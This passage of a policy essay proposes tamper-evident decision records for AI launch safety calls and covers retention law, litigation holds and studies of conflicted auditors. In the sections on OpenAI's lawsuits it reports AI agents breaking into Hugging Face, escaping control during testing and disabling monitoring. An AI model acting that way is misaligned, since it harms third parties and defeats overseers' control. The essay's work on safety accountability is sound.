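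The testers should submit their recommendation before the launch team comments on it, and nobody should be able to edit it afterwards. If the head of testing had backed down on March 2, the record would show a February 27 request for three weeks and a March 3 request for one week, and an auditor would ask why the request had shrunk.

This does not help if the testers censor themselves from the start. The form can reduce the problem by having them estimate how long it would take to answer the open question, rather than say whether they want a delay. They might still shorten the estimate, but another specialist could judge from the same results whether it was realistic.

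The record should include each person's interests even though the register also lists them, because registers change and the auditor needs to know what each person held on the day of the decision. In this case, the record also shows that the delay would have moved the launch to the last day on which the head of product could earn his bonus, so one more day's slip would have cost him $400,000. Neither document would show this alone. The timing does not prove that the bonus motivated his call on March 2, but it is a good reason to ask him about it.

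The record needs a separate field for rival releases because developers increasingly let them affect safety decisions. Fortune (2025) reported in April that OpenAI would consider releasing a model of "critical risk" if a competitor had already released a similar one. When Anthropic uses a comparison with competitors to justify going ahead at a high level of risk, it requires its Risk Reports to explain what it knows about their models and safeguards. The company should also record what it does not know. In the invented record, the entry "safeguards are unknown" would make it hard to claim later that the rival's model was just as dangerous.

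The entry on rule changes shows that the chief executive raised the threshold on February 12, before the February 24 score that would have crossed the old one. If the testers had scored only 48% by the time he made the change, he could not have known that it would matter for this model. Without the dates, an auditor might have suspected him of moving the threshold to rescue the launch. Even with them, she would want evidence that the questions had become easier.

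Dissent should be recorded in the dissenter's own words, because a summary by the person she disagrees with may leave out her argument. The board would learn almost nothing from "A tester expressed concern about the biology results." Her own objection contains a forecast that someone can check. The chief executive's reasons should be recorded in his own words too, because they can also be checked. For example, his first reason was wrong if an amateur finds the third way of asking in two days.

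The review date should fall when new evidence is due. On March 24 the testers will have finished the three weeks of work they asked for, and the committee can compare the result with both predictions. If the scores have levelled off at 63%, the chief executive's decision will look better. If they have reached 74%, the committee can restrict the model and consider whether to give the testers' next request more weight. One case is weak evidence of anybody's judgement, but after 20 reviews the committee would know how often the company's overrides turned out well.

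### Does it take too long?

Most of the information in the record already exists. The testers have written up their results, the company knows who owns its shares, and someone has presumably given customers a release date. Suppose one person takes six hours to assemble the record and six participants each take half an hour to check it, for a total of nine hours. Six testers working full time for a month would spend about 960 hours on the tests, so the record would add less than 1% to the time spent.

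Testers make dozens of choices a day, and recording each one in a table would add work without benefiting anyone. A sensible rule would reserve the full record for launches, overrides, changes to thresholds, and resuming work after an incident. For most other safety decisions, two lines with a date, a name and a reason would do. Such a note would have been enough when OpenAI's responders advised in June that the cybersecurity test did not need to stop.

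Emergencies need a further exception. An engineer who believes that a model has escaped from its test environment should stop the test first and write about it later. Before a restart, there is usually time to think, but also commercial pressure to hurry. The company could therefore let anyone in charge of a test stop it without paperwork, but require a written record before the test resumes.

Keeping records should add little delay, though a company might also worry that it will leave no time to respond to a rival. Under the legal regimes in California and the EU, the company should already have assessed a new model's risks, so it would only need to add a few lines on why it is releasing the model. If it can't write them, the decision itself is probably a bigger problem than the missing record.

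### Will people write for the lawyers?

The more serious objection is that even a complete record could mislead, because people write differently when they expect an auditor or a court to read their words. Executives may write phrases such as "after careful consideration of all relevant factors" in place of their real reasons, and discuss the real ones by phone. Testers may exaggerate their doubts to protect themselves in case something goes wrong.

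The form can make this harder. Most of its fields are for facts that can be checked elsewhere, such as dates, scores and shareholdings, so false entries are easy to expose. The rules for completing it could exclude reasons that would apply equally well to any launch. Somebody outside the launch team should assemble the record, and each participant should be able to correct her own part by adding a dated note. These measures would commit an executive to a stated reason before he knew how the launch would turn out, though he could still hide his motive.

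Records may also make executives too cautious. If they override the testers and the model causes harm, the record will be evidence against them, but hardly anyone will ask about a delay to a model that was safe all along, even if the delay did harm. The company can partly correct this imbalance by recording and reviewing delays in the same way. The committee should also learn if three weeks of extra testing repeatedly found nothing.

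Some defensive writing will remain, especially in companies that face many lawsuits. This is a smaller problem than having no record, because even a guarded entry gives an auditor a date, a list of names and a claim to check. In the dispute over GPT-4 Turbo, even a sentence carefully worded by a lawyer would have been more useful than the participants' later memories.

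## Keeping the records: retention, deletion and legal exposure

An auditor may first ask for the record of the March launch two years later, after an accident, when the head of product has left and the company has changed its chat system. She will need to know whether the record still exists and is complete, whether it was written at the time, and whether it has been altered since.

A company can pass some of these tests and fail others. It might have flawless records of 19 launches but have lost the twentieth, or have all 20 but have written one from memory after customers had praised the model. The auditor can catch a missing record if the company numbers its records and she compares them with its public release dates. Late records and undisclosed edits are harder to detect, so the company has to guard against them when it files each record.

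### Closing the file

Financial auditors in the United States work under detailed rules of this kind, mainly those in *AS 1215*, a standard from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of listed companies. *AS 1215* requires an audit file to allow an experienced auditor who had no part in the work to understand what the team did, what it found, who did the work and when. An AI developer could use the same test. A biologist from another company should be able to read the March record and see why the testers wanted three more weeks.

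Auditors must assemble the final file within 14 days of releasing their report. The limit used to be 45 days, according to the Federal Register. Bramwell, in *New PCAOB Rules Would Push Auditors to Assemble Final Documentation More Quickly*, reported that electronic files take less time to complete and that a shorter period leaves less opportunity for improper changes. After the deadline, auditors may not delete anything, as Hanzo, a vendor of record-keeping software, explains. They may add material, but must record the date, author and reason for each addition.

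Fourteen days would be too long to keep the file open for a launch decision. The chief executive decided on March 3 and the model came out on March 10, so by March 17 he would know how its first week had gone. The company should close the file before the release. If he later thinks of a better reason for launching, he can add it with its own date so the auditor can see that it came afterwards.

### Storage and custody

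The company should store closed records so that people can add to them but cannot overwrite or erase them. For many years, the Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 17a-4 required American securities brokers to store records this way. Since 2023 the rule has also let them use an ordinary system if it logs every change and can recreate the original.

A cheap way to expose tampering is to give each record a fingerprint. A hash function is a calculation that turns a text of any length into a short string of characters, and changing one letter of the text produces a completely different string. If the March record is the third in its series, the company calculates

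fingerprint 3 = hash(record 3 + date and time + fingerprint 2).

If somebody later changes the testers' request from three weeks to one, fingerprint 3 will no longer match the record, and neither will any later fingerprint, because each depends on the one before. An administrator could hide the change by recalculating them all, so the company should send the latest fingerprint to an outsider every week. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the decision, but the outsider can later use it to check whether the company's copy has changed since it was filed. This check can't detect a record that was already false when it was filed.

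Nobody whose launches are in the records should run the system. A records officer who reports to the board's safety committee would be better placed to run it than the company's lawyers, who are the obvious candidates but whose job includes defending the company. This would be particularly true if nobody could delete a record without the committee's approval.

### When a dispute is coming

Arthur Andersen audited Enron, an energy company whose bankruptcy was then the largest in history (Treasury & Risk, 2012). In October 2001, after Andersen learned that the Securities and Exchange Commission was looking into Enron, the partner in charge of the account told his team to comply with the firm's document retention policy. Staff shredded papers and deleted files until early November, when the Commission subpoenaed the firm.

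A jury convicted Andersen of obstruction. In *Arthur Andersen LLP v. United States* (2005), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction because the trial judge had not required the jury to find that the firm knew it was doing wrong. The Court added that in ordinary circumstances a manager may properly tell staff to follow a valid retention policy. Whether an order to delete files is criminal can therefore depend on when it is given. At Andersen, the order came from the partner whose own audits the files described, which is a good argument for having an independent custodian.

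Congress had by then passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, earlier law had two gaps. One offence applied to people who corruptly persuaded others to destroy evidence, but not to someone who shredded it alone. Another applied only if a proceeding was already under way. The U.S. Code's *Section 1519* (2011), which the Act created, closes both gaps. Anyone who knowingly destroys, alters or falsifies a record, intending to obstruct a matter within the jurisdiction of a federal department or agency, faces up to 20 years in prison. This applies even if the person acted only in contemplation of such a matter.

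McLane's *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act* points out that the offence applies to private companies as well as listed ones, so it covers AI developers. But prosecutors must prove intent, and an inquiry by a state alone would not be a federal matter. The section also does not require anyone to create a record. A companion offence, set out in the U.S. Code's *Destruction of corporate audit records* (2021), carries up to ten years in prison for accountants who fail to keep their working papers on listed companies for five years. It does not cover people who audit the safety of AI models.

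Separately from the criminal law, American courts expect a company to stop deleting relevant material once it can reasonably foresee a lawsuit. Lawyers call this a litigation hold. The company suspends automatic deletion, tells the staff concerned, and copies the laptops and phones of people who are leaving. If it still loses electronic evidence, a federal court can order measures to repair the harm to the other side. If the company lost the evidence intentionally, to keep it from the other side, the court can also tell the jury to presume that the evidence was unfavourable to the company.

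After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, 15 attorneys general, led by Iowa's, formally demanded that the company preserve evidence (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). Their letter listed 11 categories of material and warned of sanctions for destroying any of it. One category covered concerns, complaints and recommendations about additional safeguards in testing, which would include dissent that OpenAI had rejected. The Next Web's *15 states want every record of the OpenAI agent* describes such a notice as the standard first step before litigation.

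A company should start preserving records before attorneys general send it a letter. Suppose a developer in OpenAI's position deleted chats after 30 days. A message sent on June 27, when OpenAI's responders advised against stopping the test, would have been deleted on July 27. That was six days after OpenAI publicly announced the break-in and a week before the attorneys general wrote on August 3.

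Holds are easier to defend if the company also logs what it deletes. *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026), which the Alabama Attorney General's Office issued to OpenAI that August, required the company to identify who had destroyed any relevant document, when, how and why. It also treated every draft that differed from the final version as a separate document. A company without a deletion log would have to reconstruct the answers from memory, and a routine deletion might look suspicious.

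### Chat messages

Staff settle many questions in chat before anyone fills in a form. Google used to delete one-to-one chats after 24 hours unless the people in them turned on a history setting. In 2023 Judge James Donato found that Google had failed to preserve chats for an antitrust case because it had left employees to decide which ones to keep. He told the jury in Epic Games' part of the case that it could infer that the lost messages would have hurt Google.

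Keeping every message forever would be excessive and would lead staff to discuss more by phone. A developer could instead keep messages from the people on its list of those who influence safety decisions, at least in the channels they use for testing and launches. It could delete other messages on a normal schedule. Anyone who makes or changes a safety decision in a chat or call should enter it in the decision record within a day.

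### How long to keep them

Retention periods vary with the field and with the event that starts the clock.

| Regime | What to keep | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|
| Audits of listed US companies (AS 1215) | Audit documentation | 7 years from release of the report |
| UK investment firms (FCA rules) | Record of conflicts | 5 years |
| US federally funded research (42 CFR Part 50) | Researchers' disclosures and the university's response | 3 years from the final expenditure report |
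| US drug and device approval (21 CFR Part 54) | Records of investigators' financial interests | 2 years after approval |
| EU code of practice | Model documentation | 10 years after the model reaches the market |
| EU code of practice | Information on serious incidents | 5 years from the document or the incident, whichever is later |
| New York's RAISE Act, as first passed in 2025 | Safety protocol and test results | As long as the model is deployed, plus 5 years |

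Congress set the seven-year retention period for auditors in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, according to the PCAOB's *Auditing Standard No. 3*. New York later amended the RAISE Act, so developers should check the final text before relying on the period in the table.

The date a retention period starts can matter more than its length. Suppose a developer approves and launches a model in March 2027 and withdraws it in March 2035. If the developer had to keep the records for two years from approval, it could destroy them in 2029, while the model was still on sale. A seven-year period would also end before the withdrawal, in 2034. A ten-year period would end in 2037, and a period lasting until five years after withdrawal would end in 2040. The last rule fits the risk best, because a model can cause harm as long as people use it. However, if the developer has published the model's weights, that period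 has no clear end, because anyone can keep running a copy.

Companies should keep old versions of the conflict register for as long as they keep the decision records that refer to them. Otherwise, an auditor who learns in 2034 of a secret bonus from 2027 could find the record of the launch decision but not what the company knew about the interests of the people who made it. Storing the old versions costs almost nothing, since each launch adds only a few pages.

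Storing all raw test logs for a decade might cost more than it was worth. The attorneys general quoted a report that OpenAI's evaluations generated so much data that employees sometimes struggled to keep up. But a developer that deleted its logs after a month could lose evidence before anyone knew to look for it. Reuters reported that AI companies had often disclosed their agents' break-ins weeks or months afterwards, in some cases only after independent researchers had discovered them. A developer could reasonably keep all logs for a year or two, and those behind a safety decision for as long as the decision record.

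### Reasons not to write things down

A company that records a trade-off may be writing evidence against itself. In a 1973 memo, Edward Ivey, an engineer at General Motors, estimated that deaths in fuel-fed fires cost the company $2.40 per car. In 1999 a Los Angeles jury that had seen the memo awarded $4.9 billion to six people burned in a crash, though the judge later cut this to about $1.2 billion. General Motors maintained that the memo had not influenced the car's design. Executives could easily conclude from the case that they should not put such estimates in writing.

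The March record would be at least as awkward in court, because it documents both the refusal to allow three more weeks and the chief executive's shareholding.

California's lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in shows that AI developers face the same incentive, since a developer that had counted and published nothing would have given the state less to quote. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's Office relies on OpenAI's admission that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that the company reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The state also cites OpenAI's disclosure that agents inside the company could disable monitoring, according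 to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

Some companies act on this incentive. In the federal government's antitrust case over Google's search engine, Judge Amit Mehta wrote in 2024 that he was taken aback by "the lengths to which Google goes to avoid creating a paper trail", but he declined to impose sanctions.

But missing records also carry risks. In June 2026 Florida's attorney general accused OpenAI of suppressing internal safety warnings (Fischer, *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman*). A company facing such a charge could defend itself with a dated record showing that executives had read a warning and answered it with reasons. Without that record, the only witnesses may be staff who remember giving the warning.

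### Boeing's silent minutes

The shareholders who sued Boeing's directors after the 737 MAX crashes built their case largely on what was missing from the board's records. Boeing is a Delaware corporation, and Delaware law requires directors to make a good-faith effort to monitor the central risks of the business. Before suing, the shareholders used their right to inspect company records and obtained more than 630,000 pages.

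In *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021), Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn allowed the main claim against the directors to go ahead. The papers showed no board committee responsible for aircraft safety, no regular discussion of it at board meetings, and no procedure requiring managers to report on it to the board. Zurn had to draw reasonable inferences in the shareholders' favour at that stage, and she did not decide whether the directors had neglected safety. The directors' insurers paid $237.5 million to settle the case, without admission of wrongdoing.

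Directors who leave safety out of the minutes may therefore be unable to show later that they discussed it, but the ruling gives them less reason to record the substance of the discussion. A lawyer who knew the Boeing and General Motors cases might advise a board to record that it "discussed safety for 40 minutes" and to leave out the $200 million and the three weeks. That record might protect the directors, but an auditor would learn almost nothing from it.

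California's accountancy law deals more directly with missing detail. It presumes that nobody performed a test if the auditor did not document it as required (Business and Professions Code, *Section 5097*). The auditor can rebut this by showing that the test more likely than not took place. A similar rule for AI developers would give them a reason to record specifics. If a company said its testers had tried a fourth way of asking the biology questions but had no record of it, a regulator would presume that they had tried only three.

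### What shareholders can now inspect

In March 2025 Delaware narrowed the inspection right that the Boeing shareholders had used. Shareholders must now describe their purpose and the records they want with reasonable particularity. They can normally get formal documents, such as board minutes, papers given to the board, and questionnaires about directors' and officers' independence. To get other records, such as emails, they generally have to show a compelling need and give clear and convincing evidence that the records are necessary. If the company has no minutes, a court can order it to produce the nearest equivalent.

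The amendment makes it less risky to keep bland minutes, because shareholders will find it harder to compare them with executives' emails. It also gives executives a motive to keep the March record from the board, since shareholders with a proper purpose can probably obtain it if it goes there. The company's rules should therefore require executives to send the record to the board.

At OpenAI, the committee that can halt launches belongs to the Foundation, which has no shareholders, so an investor's right to inspect the business's records probably does not cover records that only the Foundation holds. Attorneys general can still subpoena the Foundation's records, and the 2025 amendment does not limit what either side can demand once a lawsuit is under way.

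### Legal privilege

Companies can also withhold records by claiming privilege. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to obtain or give legal advice. It does not protect the underlying facts, so the testers' score of 61% would not become privileged because somebody emailed it to a lawyer. A related doctrine protects documents that a party prepares because it expects litigation. A decision record that the company fills in before every launch, as part of its ordinary business, has a weak claim to either protection.

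Staff may try to strengthen a claim of legal privilege by copying lawyers into messages. In 2022 the US Justice Department accused Google of training employees to do this with ordinary business emails. Google denied it, and the judge, Amit Mehta, declined to penalise the company. Even an unsuccessful privilege claim can lead to months of argument over what the other side may read.

A developer can avoid much of this by keeping legal advice in a separate document. In the dispute over GPT-4 Turbo, for instance, OpenAI could have recorded the decision that the model needed no review and the name of whoever made that decision, while its lawyers kept their reasoning in their own file. Separation would also help an outside auditor. A company may lose privilege over legal advice by showing it to outsiders, so its lawyers might refuse to let the auditor see a record that contained any.

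Privilege lets a company withhold the contents of a document, but usually not the fact that it exists. Alabama's subpoena requires OpenAI to preserve the originals of all documents it withholds or redacts as privileged, and to list each one with its type, date, subject, author, recipients and the legal basis for the claim. If the head of product had written to the company's top lawyer on March 2 about the launch date, an investigator could see this from the list and ask both of them why.

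### California's suit against OpenAI

At the end of September 2026, the California Attorney General's Office announced that it had subpoenaed OpenAI about cybersecurity incidents involving its models (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). OpenAI said it looked forward to providing information, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. On November 16, the state sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC for public nuisance and unfair competition.

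In its complaint, the state alleges that OpenAI obstructed its investigation and refused to give details of all the incidents the company knew about. It says OpenAI answered the subpoenas with public information, blog posts and "redacted copies of a few dozen external communications". By that account, the state has received no internal messages or decision papers about how OpenAI ran the tests.

OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it has briefed the attorney general's office several times (Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*). It also points to a technical report it published and an independent report it commissioned. Both sides could be right about the facts, because a company can hold many briefings and hand over few documents. But a briefing gives investigators the company's account at the time of the briefing. Investigators would need records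 written on June 27 or July 7 to find out what OpenAI's staff knew on those dates.

The thin response is also weak evidence about the state of OpenAI's files. Seven weeks is not long for a large company to search its records and argue over the scope of a subpoena. OpenAI may also have redacted passages to protect trade secrets or details of unfixed security flaws. No court had tested any of the allegations when The Vanguard reported on the filing. On November 22 the attorney general, Rob Bonta, repeated in his newsletter that OpenAI had "disregarded red flags", according to Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*.

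Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that discovery in the suit, when each side must give the other its relevant documents, could produce a fuller account of what happened. Myrow added that this depends on the case not settling before trial. A settlement might bring better safeguards sooner but leave the internal records unpublished.

A numbered series of decision records would narrow such a dispute. The company could give investigators an index with the date and subject of each decision, and the two sides could argue over which records the state may read. The state would no longer have to rely on the company's description of which records exist.

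## What experiments show about conflicted judgement and its remedies

An auditor with a complete file on the March launch could see that the head of testing held $2 million of shares, but not what she would have recommended without them. Researchers can study how interests affect judgement by giving similar people the same evidence but different interests, or by comparing judgements before and after a change in who pays for them. They have done this in accounting, credit rating, medicine and pollution control, and some studies also test remedies.

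### Bias in private judgements

If a conflicted assessor knows the truth and slants only her public report, a company could ask for her private opinion and reward her for accuracy. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) tested this idea with 112 paid volunteers. In each group of four, a buyer and a seller, each with an adviser, negotiated the price of a company. All four read the same information about it.

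Each adviser wrote a report for the negotiators and a private valuation that only the experimenters saw. Eight professors of accounting and finance had valued the company at $14 million, and an adviser whose private valuation came within $3 million of theirs earned an extra $3. Advisers could therefore only lose money by slanting their private valuations. Even so, the sellers' advisers privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' advisers at $9.8 million.

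The advisers knew that their roles had influenced them, but greatly underestimated how much. Buyers' advisers thought their role had lowered their valuations by about $130,000 on average, yet those valuations averaged $4.2 million below the professors' figure. In a similar experiment with another 112 people, 57% of advisers bet that their valuations were within $1.5 million of the professors', but only 25% of the advisers' valuations were.

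In the first group, some advisers earned a flat $9, some earned more if their client got a better price, and some depended on their client to award them up to $10 of future business. The pay scheme made no significant difference to their private valuations. This is weak evidence that money doesn't matter, because each combination of role and pay scheme had only nine or ten advisers, and a few dollars are a poor proxy for $2 million of shares. But advisers on a flat fee also favoured their own side, so paying the head of testing in cash might not make her impartial if she also had to argue for the launch.

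Advisers in the second group all earned a flat fee, but some never met their clients, some sat next to them, and some chatted with them first. Those who never met their clients erred in the clients' favour by $1.4 million on average, and the others by $3.5 million. This difference could be due to chance, so it gives only slight support for keeping testers away from the launch team.

Moore and colleagues also tested 139 professional auditors, nine of whom later withdrew their answers. The auditors read five accounting cases with no clear solution. Half read that the company had hired them, and half read that an outside investor had hired them. Auditors hired by the company approved its accounts in 29% of cases, compared with 21% for those hired by the investor. The clients were imaginary, which may have weakened the effect. The auditors also had reason to be careful, because the consent form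 mentioned auditor bias and they had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, which had just collapsed.

Unlike real auditors, participants in these experiments did not risk punishment for a false report. Moore and colleagues also acknowledged that the advisers might have kept their private figures consistent with their public ones without fully believing them. In either case, getting a tester's estimate before she has taken a public position would help. Never having had her argue for one side would be better still, because people who study evidence as advocates may find it hard to forget the arguments they looked for.

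Conflicts of interest can also affect how people judge the rules meant to control them. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University found that physicians and financial planners were biased when assessing conflict-of-interest policies for their own professions. An AI developer should therefore have outsiders help write its policy.

### Disclosure can make advice worse

Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observed in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually every policy on conflicts of interest includes disclosure. The best-known experiment on its effects is in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005). Volunteers estimated the value of coins in a jar, with advice from people who had seen the jar more closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimates were accurate, and others if they were high. Those who earned more from high estimates exaggerated more when they had to disclose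 this conflict, and the people they advised didn't discount the advice enough.

Suppose a jar contains $20. Without disclosure, a conflicted adviser says $23 and the listener, who has some doubts, guesses $22. With disclosure, the adviser says $28 and the listener takes off $3, so despite the warning the listener's guess is $5 too high instead of $2.

Cain and colleagues suggested two reasons for the exaggeration. Advisers may feel that a warning entitles them to push harder, or they may raise their figures because they expect listeners to discount the advice. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) examined both explanations in further experiments, and also found that people discounted biased advice better when they could see it next to unbiased advice. A board might similarly judge a developer's test results better if it read them alongside an independent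 team's.

Other laboratory experiments have found disclosure less harmful or even helpful, particularly when advisers face feedback, sanctions or professional norms. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that many of these favourable results come from experiments that make the adviser's lying unrealistically obvious. A patient whose doctor sincerely believes in a treatment has no such warning, and neither does a board reading a sincere tester's report. Cain helped run the original experiments, so he has a reputational interest in this debate.

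Competition between advisers might also keep them honest. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy ran another coin-jar experiment in which advisers had reputations to protect. They concluded that mandatory disclosure could still make matters worse, and might be unnecessary when advisers competed for clients. Such competition would do little to protect the public from conflicts of interest in AI testing, because the public can't choose who tests a model.

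The volunteers could only guess how far to discount a number, but a board committee reading a conflict register could order another test. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence against relying on disclosure alone than against keeping a register. However, a tester might feel freer to favour a launch once her shares were on the register.

### Who pays for the judgement

Laboratory stakes are small, so evidence from a real market is useful. In July 1974, the rating agency Standard and Poor's (S&P) stopped charging investors for its bond ratings and began charging the companies that issued the bonds, as its rival Moody's had done since 1970. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) used this change to test whether the source of payment affects ratings.

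"Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings? Historical Evidence" compares Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P also began charging issuers, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. Safer bonds are unlikely to explain the rise, since they should have affected both agencies' ratings. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a better rating.

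The average increase was about a fifth of a rating category. According to Jiang and colleagues, it lowered the interest rate on a bond by about 0.1 percentage points and saved the issuer $51,000 a year in 1974. That implies a typical bond of about $51 million:

$51,000 ÷ 0.001 = $51 million.

A shift this small would be hard to detect in any single rating. It is also unclear which ratings were more accurate, because issuers who paid S&P might have given it better information. But that would not easily explain why the increase appeared only in bonds with a larger conflict.

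Charging investors for ratings may create a different bias. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, found that Egan-Jones, an agency that investors pay, tended to upgrade bonds that offered higher returns. Some investors want such bonds but must hold more capital against those with low ratings, so they benefit from generous ratings. For AI, a fund paid for by a developer's rivals or customers would likewise introduce new interests.

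A rating agency's owners may also influence its ratings. From 2001 to 2010, two investment companies, Berkshire Hathaway and Davis Selected Advisors, together owned about 23.5% of Moody's. *Does it matter who owns Moody's?* (Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou, 2015) found that Moody's rated bonds from companies that were important holdings of these owners more favourably than S&P did. The difference grew with the size of the owners' holdings and the time they had held them. The study doesn't show that either owner asked for favourable treatment, but it suggests that auditors of AI developers should disclose their own major shareholders.

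### Drug trials that favour the sponsor

Medical research offers far more cases. The 2017 Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* combined the results of 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Together the papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Industry-sponsored studies were 27% more likely to find that the product worked and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 60 of 100 independent studies found that a product worked, about 76 of 100 industry-sponsored studies would.

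The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate on whether products worked and low on conclusions. They had only four papers on harmful side effects, too few to tell whether sponsorship made a difference.

Poor technique doesn't seem to explain the pattern. The reviewers found no difference in how well the two groups assigned patients to treatments, kept track of them, or reported all the planned outcomes. Industry-sponsored studies were better at keeping patients and researchers from knowing who received which treatment. A sponsor can influence a result even when a study does all of this well, for instance by comparing its drug with a weak alternative. An AI developer could do the same with a well-conducted test that is too easy to pass.

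Cochrane attributes the more favourable results to sponsorship, but nobody assigned sponsors to studies at random. A company may pay mainly for trials of drugs it has good reason to think will work. This would raise its success rate without any bias, although it wouldn't explain why the conclusions of industry-sponsored studies matched their own results less often.

More recent figures show a similar pattern. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 trials with industry sponsors. Results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded only by industry and 80% of those with mixed funding. Trials that published their full protocols were no less likely to favour the sponsor, but this comparison is imprecise because few trials had kept theirs private. Doctors may also cite successes more often than failures, so the percentages for these highly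 cited trials may be higher than for industry-sponsored trials in general.

Animal experiments on statins, which lower cholesterol, are an exception. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* analysed 49 such experiments. Those without industry funding reported larger benefits. The industry-sponsored papers reached favourable conclusions more often (18 of 19, against 21 of 28), though this difference could be due to chance. An auditor should therefore read an AI developer's test scores separately from its summary of them.

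### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The most useful experiment for designing a remedy took place in the Indian state of Gujarat. Industrial plants there must have an environmental audit every year if they are likely to pollute heavily. Under the ordinary system, each plant chooses and pays its own auditor, who visits three times, measures pollutants in the air and waste water, and reports to the state regulator. The regulator could disqualify auditors for false reports, but it didn't trust the reports enough to use them.

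Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, but an honest audit of a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000 rupees ($800). Many auditors therefore can't have taken all the measurements they reported.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the regulator's help. Their two-year trial covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They chose plants at random for the new system, which 233 joined, while 240 kept the old one. The new system had four parts:

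1. **Random assignment.** The researchers gave each plant an auditor at random, so it couldn't look for a lenient one or dismiss a strict one.
2. **Payment from a central pool.** The auditor earned a fixed 45,000 rupees ($900) from a fund the researchers had raised. This covered the cost of a proper audit and didn't depend on the findings.
3. **Back-checks.** Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within two weeks.
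4. **Accuracy pay.** In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the back-checks.

To calculate the accuracy pay, the researchers first compared the readings for each pollutant:

difference = (auditor's reading − back-check reading) ÷ standard deviation of back-check readings.

Dividing each difference by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely readings vary, puts different pollutants on the same scale. If an auditor reported 140 units, the back-check found 240, and the standard deviation was 100, the score was −1. The researchers averaged these scores, giving equal weight to air and water. The most accurate half of the auditors then earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average fee stayed at 45,000.

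### What happened to the reports and the pollution

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also sent the colleges to some of the plants still under the old system, without warning the auditors. The table compares the auditors' and the colleges' readings at those plants for suspended particulate matter, the fine solids and droplets in smoke.

| Reading at plants under the old system | Auditors | Back-checks |
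|---|---|---|
| Less than 75% of the legal limit | 20% | 22% |
| 75–100% of the limit | 73% | 19% |
| Above the limit | 7% | 59% |

The auditors had evidently invented many of their numbers, because the back-checks did not also cluster below the limit, as they would have if plants had been controlling their smoke just well enough to stay legal. Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system reduced this share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

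Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, as 15 of the 34 did in the second year. These firms reported more violations at plants under the new system, so the improvement can't be due entirely to better auditors. An AI developer might get more accurate reports from its existing testers if it changed their incentives.

About six months after the last audits, Duflo and colleagues measured pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system, mainly because of cleaner waste water. The effect on air pollution was small and may have been due to chance. A few very dirty plants under the old system accounted for part of the average difference, and capping the most extreme 1% of readings reduced it to 0.11 standard deviations.

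The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed, because the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from an honest report, made most of the reductions. The regulator issued a closure notice or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases in which its own inspectors found pollution above ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases below one and a half times the limit. Better reports changed plants' behaviour mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them. If executives could ignore an AI tester's findings, making them more accurate would do little for safety.

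### Why no single part gets the credit

Every plant under the new system received all the parts, so the trial can't show how much each one contributed. Testing them separately would have required more plants. Duflo and colleagues also expected the parts to depend on one another. With back-checks alone, auditors would still have a reason to be lenient, because plants would decide whom to rehire. If only their pay rose, auditors could keep the extra money without auditing more carefully. Random assignment alone would not help if the fee were too low to cover the measurements.

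There is some evidence on two parts of the new system, accuracy pay and back-checks. Reported pollution at plants under the new system fell during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay began. But accuracy pay began at all these plants at once, so another change at the start of the second year could have contributed. Auditors who had recently been back-checked also reported more accurately at plants under the old system, perhaps because they realised that checks could happen there too.

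An AI developer that adopted only back-checks, the part that would disrupt its business least, could not expect the 80% reduction, because it would still choose its testers and decide their promotions.

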